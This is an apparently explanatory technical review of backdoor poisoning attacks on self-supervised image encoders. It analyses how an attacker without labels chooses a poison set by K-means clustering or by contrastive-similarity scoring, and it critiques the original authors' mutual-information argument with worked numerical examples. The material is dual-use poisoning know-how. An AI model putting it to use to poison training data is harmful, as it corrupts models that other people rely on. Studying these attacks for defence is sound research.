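K-means can produce clusters of very different sizes. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found clusters ranging from about 2,000 to more than 10,000 images, and the larger ones usually had a lower CCR. They therefore choose the smallest cluster with enough images to fill the poisoning budget.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. With 4,500 images per class, a cluster of 10,000 must contain at least three classes, and its CCR cannot exceed 45%. A cluster of fewer than 4,500 images can come entirely from one class, though it may still be a mixture.

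In this example, the budget is 2,700 images and K-means has produced ten clusters. The table shows four of them, with invented sizes and class mixes. If a cluster of size $|C|$ contains $N_c$ images of class $c$, a random draw of $M$ images from it contains $M \cdot N_c / |C|$ images of that class on average.

| Cluster | Images | Class mix | Expected draw of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 | 95% ships, 5% airplanes | too small |
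| B | 3,000 | 85% trucks, 10% cars, 5% ships | 2,295 trucks, 270 cars, 135 ships |
| C | 5,200 | 70% horses, 20% deer, 10% dogs | 1,890 horses, 540 deer, 270 dogs |
| D | 10,400 | 35% cats, 30% dogs, 20% birds, 15% deer | 945 cats, 810 dogs, 540 birds, 405 deer |

If the other six clusters are all larger than B, the rule selects B, and the expected CCR is 85%. Cluster A is purer but 600 images short of the budget. The random draw in the last step has little effect because it leaves out only 300 of B's 3,000 images, and the number of trucks typically varies by about six. With a budget of 3,100 images, B would also be too small, and if C were the next in size, the expected CCR would drop to 70%. A small change in the budget can therefore change both the class and the purity of the poison set.

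The rule also doesn't check that the selected cluster is pure. If K-means puts 3,000 assorted images into the smallest eligible cluster, the attacker will poison them without noticing the problem.

### Good runs and bad runs

Wang and colleagues ran the selection ten times on CIFAR-10. Most runs gave a CCR far above the roughly 10% that a random draw gives, but some fell to about 20%. The attack was clearly weaker with a poison set from a run with a CCR of 45.48% than with one from a run with 86.93%. The main CIFAR-10 results for clustering all use the 86.93% set, so they show how well the attack can work after a good run but don't reflect the risk of a bad one.

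The good run was not unusual, though. In a separate table, the mean CCR with ten clusters is 82%, with a spread of 19 percentage points. Since CCR cannot exceed 100%, these figures suggest that many runs score high and a few score very low. For example, nine runs at 89% and one at 20% would average 82%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. If so, an attacker who runs K-means once would probably get a good poison set, with a small chance of getting one little better than random.

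The attacker cannot use the CCR to pick out the good runs because it requires labels, but can use measures that don't, such as φ, which k-means computes for every run. The usual practice is to restart k-means several times and keep the run with the lowest φ. In the example with trucks and ships, this would choose the right grouping, which has a φ of 1 rather than 16. De Amorim cites a benchmark study in which 100 restarts reduced the share of wrongly placed clusters from about 15% to 6% on average. Restarts helped less when the clusters were far apart.

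The pseudocode from Wang and colleagues calls K-means once, and they do not report whether their bad runs had a higher φ than their good ones. If the bad runs did, restarts could remove much of the instability. But some software restarts K-means automatically, and de Amorim describes this as the default in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. If each of the ten runs was already the best of several, more restarts might not help much. Even a low φ would not guarantee a pure poison set, because φ adds up distances across all 45,000 images while the attack uses only one cluster. On CIFAR-10, a person could look at fifty of the selected images to see whether they are mostly trucks, but an attacker who cannot interpret the pictures cannot do this.

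The instability also comes more from K-means than from clustering in general. Agglomerative clustering starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, so it has no random starting points. When Lowe and colleagues gave it the number of classes, its clusters matched the labels slightly better than those of K-means and the other algorithms they tried. But its memory use grows with the square of the number of images. A set of 45,000 images has about a billion pairs to compare, and the 500,000 images of CEM500K have about 125 billion. Wang and colleagues tested only K-means, so their results don't show how much of the instability a different clustering algorithm would remove.

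### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means needs to know K in advance. Wang and colleagues found that the true number of classes often works best, but an attacker without labels may not know it. They suggest estimating it with the silhouette score, which measures how well each image fits its own cluster compared with the next best one. For image i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other images in its cluster. Let b(i) be its average distance to the images in the closest other cluster. Then

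$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. An image deep inside a compact cluster scores close to 1, one on the border between two clusters scores about 0, and one closer to another cluster than to its own scores below 0. To choose K without labels, the attacker averages s(i) over all images for each of several values of K and picks the K with the highest average.

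| K | Silhouette score | CCR of the poison set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.74 ± 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.0814 | – |
| 10 | 0.0821 | 0.82 ± 0.19 |
| 11 | 0.0835 | 0.83 ± 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.0825 | – |
| 13 | 0.0822 | – |
| 14 | 0.0796 | – |
| 15 | – | 0.70 ± 0.24 |
| 20 | – | 0.70 ± 0.25 |

The score peaks at K = 11, one more than the true number of classes, and the CCR there is as good as at K = 10. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can estimate K well from unlabeled data. However, the scores from K = 10 to K = 13 differ by at most 0.0014, and K = 12 and K = 13 also score higher than K = 10. A different starting point for K-means could plausibly change the order. All the scores are also low. A score of 0.08 corresponds to an image whose average distance to its own cluster is 9.2 when its distance to the next cluster is 10. Low scores are common for features with hundreds of dimensions,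 where distances tend to be similar, but they give the attacker little evidence for choosing K.

The CCR figures are too noisy to rank the values of K with confidence. If the ± is a standard deviation over ten runs, the standard error of the mean is about 6 points at K = 10 and about 8 points at K = 20. The 12-point gap between the two means is then only slightly larger than its standard error of 10 points.

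There is still good reason to expect worse results at K = 20. The average cluster has 2,250 images, less than the budget of 2,700, so only clusters of above-average size are eligible. At K = 5, the average cluster has 9,000 images, as many as two whole classes contain. The best K therefore depends on the budget as well as the number of classes, but the silhouette score does not account for the budget.

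Lowe and colleagues provide broader support for the score. They found that it correlates strongly with adjusted mutual information, which measures how well clusters agree with the true labels after correcting for chance. The correlation was stronger still when they first compressed the features with UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions while trying to keep neighboring points together. Wang and colleagues computed their scores on SimCLR features and mention no such compression. But the correlation was measured across datasets and encoders, and Lowe and colleagues gave K-means the true number of classes. It therefore shows that a high score tends to go with good clusters, not that the K with the highest score is the right one. Lowe and colleagues also call the use of the score on unlabeled data unvalidated and recommend checking it against a small labeled sample, which a no-label attacker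 does not have.

Another way to choose K without labels is to run K-means many times for each K and pick the K at which the runs agree most. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) gives a partial theoretical explanation of why this works in practice, and argues that random starting points may provide enough variation for the comparison. Wang and colleagues did not try this method, though it is an obvious test given how much their ten runs differ.

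### From CIFAR-10 to uncurated collections

All the evidence on choosing K comes from CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes of equal size. Clustering also did well on ImageNet-100, where the poison set had a CCR of 94.3%, but its classes are also nearly equal in size, and people chose and checked them in advance. By contrast, *Divide and Contrast* (2021) describes image collections from the web as diverse and long-tailed, meaning that a few kinds of image are very common and a great many are rare. *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) adds that finding the rare kinds takes a large number of clusters.

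The smallest-cluster rule is less justified when the collection is long-tailed. If classes are equal in size, a cluster much larger than one class must contain several. In a long-tailed collection, a large cluster may consist entirely of one common class, while a small one may contain images from dozens of rare classes, so the attacker can no longer tell from size which clusters are pure. The attack may still work, because K-means can also split a common class into several clusters, any of which would make a good poison set. According to *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025), sampling from ordinary K-means clusters does not correct the imbalance of web data, and researchers who wanted balanced training sets used hierarchical K-means instead.

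Rare classes may also have too few images to fill the poison set. Lowe and colleagues clustered, among other datasets, a subset of BIOSCAN-1M, which contains photographs of insects. The subset has 24,799 images of 2,688 kinds, or about nine of each on average, and the most common kind has 782 times as many images as the rarest. A poison rate of 1% would require about 250 images, far more than the average kind has.

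The right number of classes may also be unclear. The iNaturalist collection of plants and animals has labels at seven levels, from kingdom to species. Lowe and colleagues found that clusters matched the broad groups well, but at the species level they captured at most 10% of the information in the labels. A cluster of assorted birds would have a CCR of 100% for a victim who wants to tell birds from mammals, but a very low one for a victim who wants to identify species. This is less of a problem for an attacker satisfied with a broad effect, since Saha and colleagues had some success when they poisoned ten kinds of cat together.

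Clusters may also follow a property unrelated to the victim's task. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit, Lowe and colleagues found that clusters matched the color and font of the digits more than their values. A poison set from such a cluster would look uniform but could contain all ten digits, and its CCR would be close to that of a random draw. Their encoders were trained on ImageNet and not on house numbers, so an encoder trained on them might do better.

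### An earlier use of clusters in place of labels

*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) had already used K-means on image features to make up for missing labels, but to protect images from unauthorized training. The owner of the images does not know how a company that scrapes them will label them, so the method sorts them into ten clusters by default and computes one faint perturbation per cluster, which pushes the features of its images toward the center of a different cluster. On a dataset of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, this reduced the test accuracy of a model trained on the protected images from 62% to 12%, and to 5% when the clusters and perturbations came from CLIP features. The results were stable for any number of clusters from ten upward, whereas the no-label backdoor seems to do worse with too many. This is probably because the protection changes every image in every cluster, so it does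 not depend on finding a single pure cluster. Unlike a backdoor, it is also meant to make the model fail on ordinary images. The method still relies on supervision, since its default encoder was trained on ImageNet labels and CLIP on captions.

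## The mutual-information argument for choosing a poison set

K-means sometimes yields a poor poison set, so Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to score any candidate set directly. They based the score on an argument from information theory, which led them to their other method, contrastive selection. The argument is a useful guide, but one step fails, so its final formula, taken literally, gives every poison set of the same size the same score.

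### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering* (Ver Steeg, Galstyan and colleagues, 2013) describes entropy as the minimum number of bits needed, on average, to encode a sample. The entropy of a photo's class is 2 bits if the photo is equally likely to show any of four classes, and 0 if every photo shows a truck.

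Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose half of a set of photos show trucks and half show ships, so the entropy of the class is 1 bit. Three quarters of the trucks have a gray background, but only one quarter of the ships do. A photo with a gray background then has a 75% probability of showing a truck, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the class. A photo with any other background has a 75% probability of showing a ship, which leaves the same amount. The mutual information between background and class is therefore 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. It would be 0 if gray backgrounds were equally common in both classes, and 1 bit if all trucks and no ships had one.

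### The trigger as a new feature of the data

A trigger has much in common with ordinary image features. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) define a feature as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each image, for example according to whether it shows cat ears. The presence of a trigger fits this definition. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, and a model trained on the altered dataset became more likely to label other images "cat" when they contained a hat. Some features have this effect without any poisoning. For example, adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a model more likely to label it "deer".

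Wang and colleagues define a variable S that is 1 for images in the poison set and 0 for all others. By choosing which images get the trigger, the attacker creates a new feature of the dataset. The attack works only if the model learns this feature, so Wang and colleagues argue that the attacker should make it as easy to learn as possible.

To turn this into a formula, they start from the principle that a self-supervised encoder should produce a representation Z with as much information as possible about the image X. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, had trained encoders directly on an objective of this kind. If training maximizes I(X;Z), Wang and colleagues reason, the attacker should choose S to depend strongly on whatever X and Z share. They measure this with a three-way quantity:

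$$I(X;Z;S) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z \mid S)$$

The first term is the information that the representation carries about the image. The second is the information that remains once we know whether the image is in the poison set. The difference is the part that S accounts for.

This quantity is hard to calculate, so they simplify it by assuming that a well-trained encoder keeps everything about the image. I(X;Z) then becomes H(X), the whole entropy of the images, and I(X;Z|S) becomes H(X|S). The attacker's goal is now to maximize

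$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

H(X) is the same whichever images the attacker poisons, so maximizing the mutual information between X and S means minimizing H(X|S), the uncertainty about the image within the poisoned and unpoisoned groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good poison set consists of images similar to each other and different from the rest.

### Why the formula cannot rank poison sets

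The conclusion sounds natural, but it does not follow from the formula. By definition, the image determines S: an image is either in the poison set or not. Someone who knows the image therefore has no uncertainty about S, so H(S|X) = 0. Writing the mutual information the other way round gives

$$I(X;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid X) = H(S) = -r \log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

where r is the poison rate. Nothing in this expression depends on which images the attacker chose. At the default rate for CIFAR-10, 6%, I(X;S) is 0.327 bits for any 2,700 images, whether they are all trucks or a random mixture. At 0.6%, the rate for ImageNet-100, it is 0.053 bits.

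A dataset of twelve different images, in three groups of four, shows why H(X|S) is misleading. The attacker poisons M = 4 of them. If all twelve are equally likely, H(X) is log₂ 12, or 3.585 bits. Knowing that an image is in the poison set leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits, and knowing that it is outside leaves eight, or 3 bits. The weighted average, H(X|S), is 2.667 bits, so I(X;S) is 0.918 bits. The result is the same whether the poison set is four nearly identical trucks or a mixture from all three groups, because entropy depends on how many images are possible and how probable each is, not on how much they resemble each other.

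Ver Steeg and colleagues made the same objection to clustering methods that maximize the mutual information between data points and cluster labels. Applying it to poison sets is a new step, not taken from a published critique of Wang and colleagues, but it requires only the definitions above. In clustering, group sizes can vary, and maximizing mutual information favors groups of equal size. Ver Steeg and colleagues consider data in two clumps with a gap between them. If one clump holds a third of the data, splitting at the gap gives 0.918 bits, while cutting through the larger clump to divide the data in half gives a full bit, so maximizing mutual information selects the worse split. Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, show for two overlapping bell curves that any sharp boundary dividing the data evenly gets the maximum score,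 wherever it lies. In a backdoor attack, the budget fixes the size of the poison set, so even this preference for a particular size can't help choose between sets.

Wang and colleagues equate their formula with information gain, the criterion that the decision-tree algorithm ID3 uses to choose a feature for splitting the data, and this comparison suggests what went wrong. Information gain measures the reduction in uncertainty about the label, H(Y) − H(Y|S), whereas their formula measures the reduction in uncertainty about the image. Many images share a label, so some splits reveal more about the label than others. If the three groups of images are classes, poisoning one whole group gives an information gain of 0.918 bits, while poisoning two images from one group and one from each of the others gives only 0.044 bits.

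### What changes when the encoder discards detail

The three-way quantity that Wang and colleagues started from does not have this problem. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) uses the chain rule of information theory to split what a representation contains about its input into a part that predicts a label and a superfluous part. With S in place of the label, the split is

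$$I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z \mid S)$$

It is exact here because the image determines S, so Z cannot reveal anything about S that the image does not. Moving the last term to the left gives

$$I(X;Z;S) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z \mid S) = I(Z;S)$$

The original quantity is the mutual information between the representation Z and membership S in the poison set. If Z keeps everything about the input X, this quantity equals H(S) for every choice of poison set, so the choice matters only when Z discards detail.

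Suppose that Z records only which of the three groups an image belongs to. If the attacker poisons one whole group, Z determines S completely. If the attacker takes two images from one group and one from each of the others, someone who sees only Z knows that the image is poisoned with a probability of 50% or 25%, which is little better than the overall rate of one third. The remaining uncertainty is

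$$H(S \mid Z) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 0.811 + 0.811) = 0.874$$

and I(Z;S) is 0.918 − 0.874 = 0.044 bits. The table gives all the ways of dividing four poisoned images among the groups.

| Poisoned images per group | CCR | I(X;S), bits | I(Z;S), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 75% | 0.918 | 0.377 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 50% | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 50% | 0.918 | 0.044 |

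I(Z;S) is highest for the pure set and falls as the mixture becomes more even. It also differs between the last two rows, which have the same CCR. This ranking depends on the encoder's loss of detail, which the simplification by Wang and colleagues removed.

The ranking also depends on computing Z from clean images. An encoder trained on the poisoned data may learn to detect the trigger. Its features then determine S for any poison set, even a random one, and I(Z;S) rises to H(S) again. The poisoned images therefore need something in common besides an easily recognized trigger.

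Wang and colleagues say that SSL theory commonly assumes Z keeps everything, and cite *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2020). But that paper's main results are about what an encoder can discard. Tsai and colleagues assume that two views of an image share nearly everything a later task needs, such as the object, and differ mostly in irrelevant details, such as style. They show that a representation can then keep nearly all the relevant information and drop the irrelevant information, except for any that both views contain. A trigger visible in both views falls under this exception. It is unrelated to the object, but the encoder cannot discard it while keeping everything the views share.

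Their results do not guarantee that an encoder will discard the rest. A representation that keeps every detail also contains everything the two views share, so it satisfies the basic contrastive objective just as well. Tsai and colleagues add a separate term to the loss to make the encoder discard what it does not need.

### Information that a simple classifier can use

The toy encoder gives every image in a group the same output. Real encoders output hundreds of decimal numbers, so two photographs are unlikely to get identical features. If every photograph's features are unique, they determine the image and therefore S, so I(Z;S) equals H(S) for every poison set. An observer with unlimited computing power and a list of the poisoned images could look up any feature vector to see whether its image was poisoned. The difference between a pure set and a random one appears only when the observer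 has to use a simpler rule.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure for this situation. They specify a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear classifiers, and define usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid Z)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid Z)$ is the lowest average penalty any predictor in the family can achieve when given Z, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the true value of S. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S)$ is the lowest average penalty without Z. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) accordingly describes usable information as relative to the observer.

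Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader without the key. Decryption creates usable information without adding any mutual information. Similarly, an encoder cannot add to the information that pixels contain about what a photo shows, but it can make that information available to a simple classifier.

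Suppose an encoder places the twelve images at positions 1 to 12 on a line, with the three groups at 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. The observer may cut the line once and must assign the same probability of poisoning to all images on the same side.

- If the poison set is the group at 1–4, one cut isolates it and the usable information is 0.918 bits.
- If the poison set is spread over positions 1, 4, 7 and 10, the best cut gives only 0.143 bits.
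- If the poison set is the middle group, at 5–8, the best cut gives 0.252 bits, although the group is pure.

Ordinary mutual information would be 0.918 bits in all these cases. With two cuts, the observer could isolate the middle group, and with seven it could also isolate the scattered set, so the sets would no longer differ in score. The score therefore depends on both the encoder and the family of predictors. Predictors from a family that is too weak cannot isolate some pure sets, while those from one that is too powerful can isolate any set, pure or not.

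### Why contrastive learning works anyway

The premise that self-supervised training succeeds because it maximizes mutual information also has problems. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested it in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They split each image into top and bottom halves, trained encoders for both with InfoNCE and a related objective, and used a linear probe to identify the digit from the features of the top half. The raw pixels of the top half gave about 85% accuracy.

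One experiment used only invertible encoders, whose output always allows exact reconstruction of the input. Training therefore could not change the mutual information between the two halves, yet accuracy still rose. Another experiment trained an invertible encoder to make classification as hard as possible. Its features were much worse for classification than raw pixels, even though they contained exactly as much information.

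Other experiments varied the critic, the function that scores how well two representations match. A more flexible critic can estimate mutual information more accurately, but training with one produced features that barely beat raw pixels, while a simple critic led to clearly better features. Tschannen and colleagues also trained two types of encoder to reach the same estimate of mutual information, and the convolutional networks gave much better features than the fully connected ones. They conclude that the success of these methods is only loosely connected to mutual information and may have more to do with metric learning, which trains an encoder to place similar items close together and different ones far apart.

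These experiments used small networks and simple images, but the one with invertible encoders closely resembles the problem of choosing a poison set. Wang and colleagues say that I(X;S) is intractable because they do not know the distribution of images, and replace it with a similarity score modeled on InfoNCE, a lower bound on mutual information. But I(X;S) equals H(S), which is the same for every set of a given size. If a lower bound differs between two such sets, the difference comes entirely from how far the bound falls below I(X;S). As with the invertible encoders, the estimate can still help choose between sets even though the quantity it estimates is constant.

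Ver Steeg and colleagues found this happening in clustering. Their estimate of mutual information uses the distances between neighboring points. With few data points, the estimate is higher when the boundary runs through a gap, because points close to a boundary increase the estimated uncertainty of the cluster labels. With more data, the estimate becomes more accurate and is higher for equal halves, so the clusters get worse. The methods worked on small datasets because the estimation error happened to favor natural groups.

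One remedy is to build similarity into the objective. Ohl and colleagues replace the measure inside mutual information with alternatives, some of which account for the distances between data points. Usable information accounts for these distances indirectly when the observer is limited to simple rules, such as a linear boundary in feature space. Contrastive selection compares features by their dot products, so its score is easier to justify as a rough measure of usable information than as an estimate of I(X;S). Wang and colleagues tested neither alternative.

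### What the argument still explains

The argument does explain why a label-aware attacker poisons a single class. Wang and colleagues point out that the true class Y can replace Z. The original formula works in this case because a class label discards nearly everything else about an image. Since the image determines S, I(X;Y;S) equals I(Y;S). On CIFAR-10, a poison set of 2,700 images from a single class gives an I(Y;S) of 0.230 bits. If 87% of the set comes from one class and the rest is spread evenly over the others, as a good run of K-means might produce, the value is 0.163 bits. For a random set, it is close to zero.

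The argument suggests that an attacker without labels should generally prefer a group of images that a simple rule can recognize from clean features. This works only if such groups correspond to the victim's classes, and the clusters of house numbers that Lowe and colleagues found mostly did not.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues had more success with a random draw from the target class than with its most central images, so the most recognizable group is not necessarily the most effective. Each of their sets came entirely from one class, so I(Y;S) was the same for all of them and cannot explain the difference. I(Y;S) also leaves out the trigger's design and the victim's training method.

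Khaddaj and colleagues instead measure a feature's strength by its effect on trained models. They define strength as the change in a model's average output on images with the feature when the training set contains one more such image. To estimate it for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They had chosen the poisoned images at random and relabeled them as a single class, so the labels linked the square to that class. Without labels, the choice of images has to create the link. A smaller experiment could test whether usable information predicts how well a poison set creates this link, by computing usable information for many poison sets of the same size, training an encoder on each, and comparing the values with the resulting ASR.

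## Choosing the poison set by contrastive similarity

Contrastive selection scores groups of images directly, without clustering them first. A group scores well if its members resemble each other and differ from the most similar images outside it. The score can differ between poison sets of the same size, unlike the mutual information I(X;S) from which Wang and colleagues derived it.

### Scoring a whole poison set

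Wang and colleagues begin with a score modeled on InfoNCE. For a poison set P of M images, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCE}}(P) = \sum_{x \in P} \sum_{x^+ \in P} f(x)^\top f(x^+) - \sum_{x \in P} \log \sum_{x' \notin P} \exp\left( f(x)^\top f(x') \right)$$

Here f is the selection encoder. The left part adds up the similarities between all pairs of images in the poison set. The right part subtracts a penalty for each poisoned image, and the penalty grows with that image's similarity to images outside the set. A temperature τ appears in the text but not in the formula.

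The left part has a simple geometric meaning:

$$\sum_{x \in P} \sum_{x^+ \in P} f(x)^\top f(x^+) = \Big\lVert \sum_{x \in P} f(x) \Big\rVert^2 = M^2 \lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

where μ is the average of the features in the set, the point toward which poisoning pulls the trigger. Take the toy encoder that puts cats, dogs, trucks and ships at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A set of 20 trucks scores 400, a set of 14 trucks and two of each other class scores 144, and a set with five of each scores 0. A high left part therefore means that the pulls on the trigger do not cancel out, at least in the selection encoder's features. The victim's encoder may arrange the images differently.

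To save computation, Wang and colleagues replace the right part. For each poisoned image x they keep only its M hard negatives $N_x$, the most similar images outside the set, and subtract those similarities directly. They call the result Total Contrastive Similarity (TCS):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TCS}}(P) = \sum_{x \in P} \sum_{x^+ \in P} f(x)^\top f(x^+) - \sum_{x \in P} \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)^\top f(x')$$

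A poison set of 2,700 CIFAR-10 images forms about 114 million pairs with the images outside it, and TCS keeps 7.3 million of them. The saving in computation is smaller than this reduction, because finding the images most similar to a given image requires comparing it with all the others.

### One candidate set per image

Finding the poison set with the highest TCS would mean comparing every possible set, and the number of ways to choose 2,700 images out of 45,000 has more than 4,400 digits. Wang and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, but they give no proof. The left part alone resembles a known NP-hard problem in graph theory, finding the k points in a network with the strongest connections among themselves.

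They therefore consider only one candidate set per image, or 45,000 sets for CIFAR-10. The candidate for image x, called the anchor, consists of the M images most similar to x, including x itself. If $s_k(x)$ is the k-th highest similarity between x and any image in the dataset, the score of the anchor is

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} s_k(x) - \sum_{k=M+1}^{2M} s_k(x)$$

For each image, the program adds up the M highest similarities and subtracts the sum of the next M. It then puts the trigger on the images in the neighborhood of the highest-scoring image. A high score indicates a tight group with a gap around it.

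This shortcut compares the images only with the anchor, not with each other. Suppose all features have length 1 and an anchor lies between trucks on one side and ships on the other, each 40 degrees away from it. Every neighbor has a similarity of 0.77 to the anchor, but a truck and a ship have a similarity of only 0.17 to each other. The problem shrinks as the neighbors get closer to the anchor. If they all have a similarity of at least 0.95 to it, any two of them have a similarity of at least 0.8.

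The budget also affects which groups score well. Imagine a class of n images, each with similarity a to every image in the class and a lower similarity b to every image outside it. The score of an anchor in that class is then

$$\ell = \begin{cases} n\,(a-b) & \text{if } n \le M \\ (2M-n)(a-b) & \text{if } M \le n \le 2M \\ 0 & \text{if } n \ge 2M \end{cases}$$

The score is highest when the class is the same size as the budget, so the rule favors groups of about that size, much like the smallest-cluster rule. With 4,500 images per class and a budget of 2,700, the score is 900(a − b), because 1,800 of the 2,700 images it subtracts belong to the anchor's own class. If the budget is less than half the class size, the class boundary no longer affects the score. Real similarities fall off gradually, so the rule would then favor a compact subgroup within a class.

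### A worked example

The table shows three invented images and the six highest similarities for each, with a budget of M = 3. The first similarity is always 1.00 because each image is its own nearest neighbor.

| Image | Three highest | Next three | Sum of highest | Sum of next | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.40, 0.38, 0.35 | 2.88 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| B | 1.00, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 0.10 |
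| C | 1.00, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.23 | 1.72 |

The rule selects A and its two nearest neighbors. If it only maximized the sum of the highest similarities, it would select B, which lies in a crowded region where the next images are almost as similar to B as its nearest neighbors are. That region could belong to one class or to several classes that look alike. If the rule only minimized the sum of the next similarities, it would select C, which is not very similar to any image, even its nearest neighbors.

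A beats C by only 0.03, so a small difference in feature length could change the winner. The formulas use plain dot products, and the pseudocode shows no separate step that scales the features. If C's feature vector were 5% longer, its similarity to itself would rise by 10% and its other similarities by 5%. C would then score 1.86 and beat A. Scaling all features to length 1 removes this effect.

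### The fuller score and the simpler one

Wang and colleagues justify moving from the InfoNCE-style score to TCS by noting that the logarithm in the InfoNCE-style score is at least as large as the highest similarity inside it. This supports subtracting one similarity per image, but TCS subtracts M of them, so it gives the outside images much more weight than the InfoNCE-style score does.

In the worked example, if the three outside images are the only ones, applying the logarithm to each anchor gives 1.40 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.77 for C, so A still wins. If the budget were 2,700 and the average similarities within the groups stayed the same, B's lead over A in the left part would grow to 63, while the logarithm can differ by at most 2 between any two images if the features have length 1. B would then win, and the outside images would have almost no effect under the formula as printed.

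In Wang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the two scores performed about equally well. The fuller score gave a CCR of 89.30% and an ASR of 87.92%, compared with 90.41% and 88.21% for TCS. They do not say how they searched for the best set under the fuller score or how they weighted its parts, so the result is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. They also do not explain why clean accuracy was 82.54% with the fuller score and 86.43% with TCS. The two poison sets were the same size and almost equally pure, so this difference may come from the training run rather than the score.

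### Removing one half of the score

To see whether both halves of the score matter, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with each half alone, using SimCLR as the victim.

| Dataset | Selection | CCR | Clean accuracy | Poison accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Both halves | 90.41% | 86.43% | 19.59% | 88.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar inside only | 98.33% | 86.71% | 25.04% | 82.48% |
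| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar outside only | 62.74% | 86.31% | 40.13% | 39.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 10.70% | 86.90% | 68.54% | 14.93% |
| ImageNet-100 | Both halves | 99.72% | 61.48% | 19.34% | 74.46% |
| ImageNet-100 | Similar inside only | 38.75% | 62.06% | 53.84% | 1.79% |
| ImageNet-100 | Dissimilar outside only | 44.44% | 61.52% | 44.54% | 3.31% |
| ImageNet-100 | Random | 1.71% | 61.96% | 58.54% | 1.17% |

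On ImageNet-100, using either half alone produces a poison set of mixed classes and an ASR below 4%. This is probably because some of the hundred classes look alike, so the most crowded region of feature space contains several of them, as with image B. CIFAR-10 has only ten distinct classes, and its most crowded region happened to lie almost entirely in one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that removing either half makes the backdoor ineffective on ImageNet-100. This is true when the attack is measured by ASR, but an untargeted attack also succeeds if it lowers accuracy on triggered images. With only the outside half, accuracy fell from 61.52% on clean images to 44.54% on triggered ones. The errors were spread over many classes, so the ASR did not reflect them.

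### Why the purest set is not always the strongest

On CIFAR-10, a poison set with a CCR of 98.33% had a lower ASR than one with a CCR of 90.41%. The table gives a single result for each variant, and two poison sets can also differ in their main class, which matters because some classes are easier to attack than others. On ImageNet-100, two label-aware poison sets that Wang and colleagues took from different classes both had a CCR of 100%, but one reached an ASR of 53.53% and the other 74.99%. The six-point gap in ASR on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that the outside half makes a pure set more effective.

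CCR also predicts ASR only loosely in their other results. Nine of the poison sets they chose without labels had a CCR above 80% and were used to poison a SimCLR victim on CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger at the default rate. Their ASR ranged from 82% to 99%, and its correlation with CCR works out to about −0.2, so CCR does not rank the good sets. It can still identify a bad one, since every set with a CCR below 70% in the same setting had an ASR below 60%.

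The CCR also does not measure how the images outside the main class are spread across other classes. If 39% of a poison set is in one class, the rest could come from two other classes or from thirty, and the average of the features would differ between these cases.

The CCR also doesn't measure how well the poisoned images represent their class. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) examined where poisoned images end up in feature space. They mixed 800 poisoned images with 800 clean ones from each class, then looked up the nearest neighbors of other clean images from the target class. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of these neighbors were poisoned images, and roughly as many were clean images of the target class. In supervised attacks, poisoned images were about as rare among the neighbors as images of an unrelated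 class. Li and colleagues explain that in contrastive learning, the poisoned images' content ties them to the target class, while the trigger ties them to each other.

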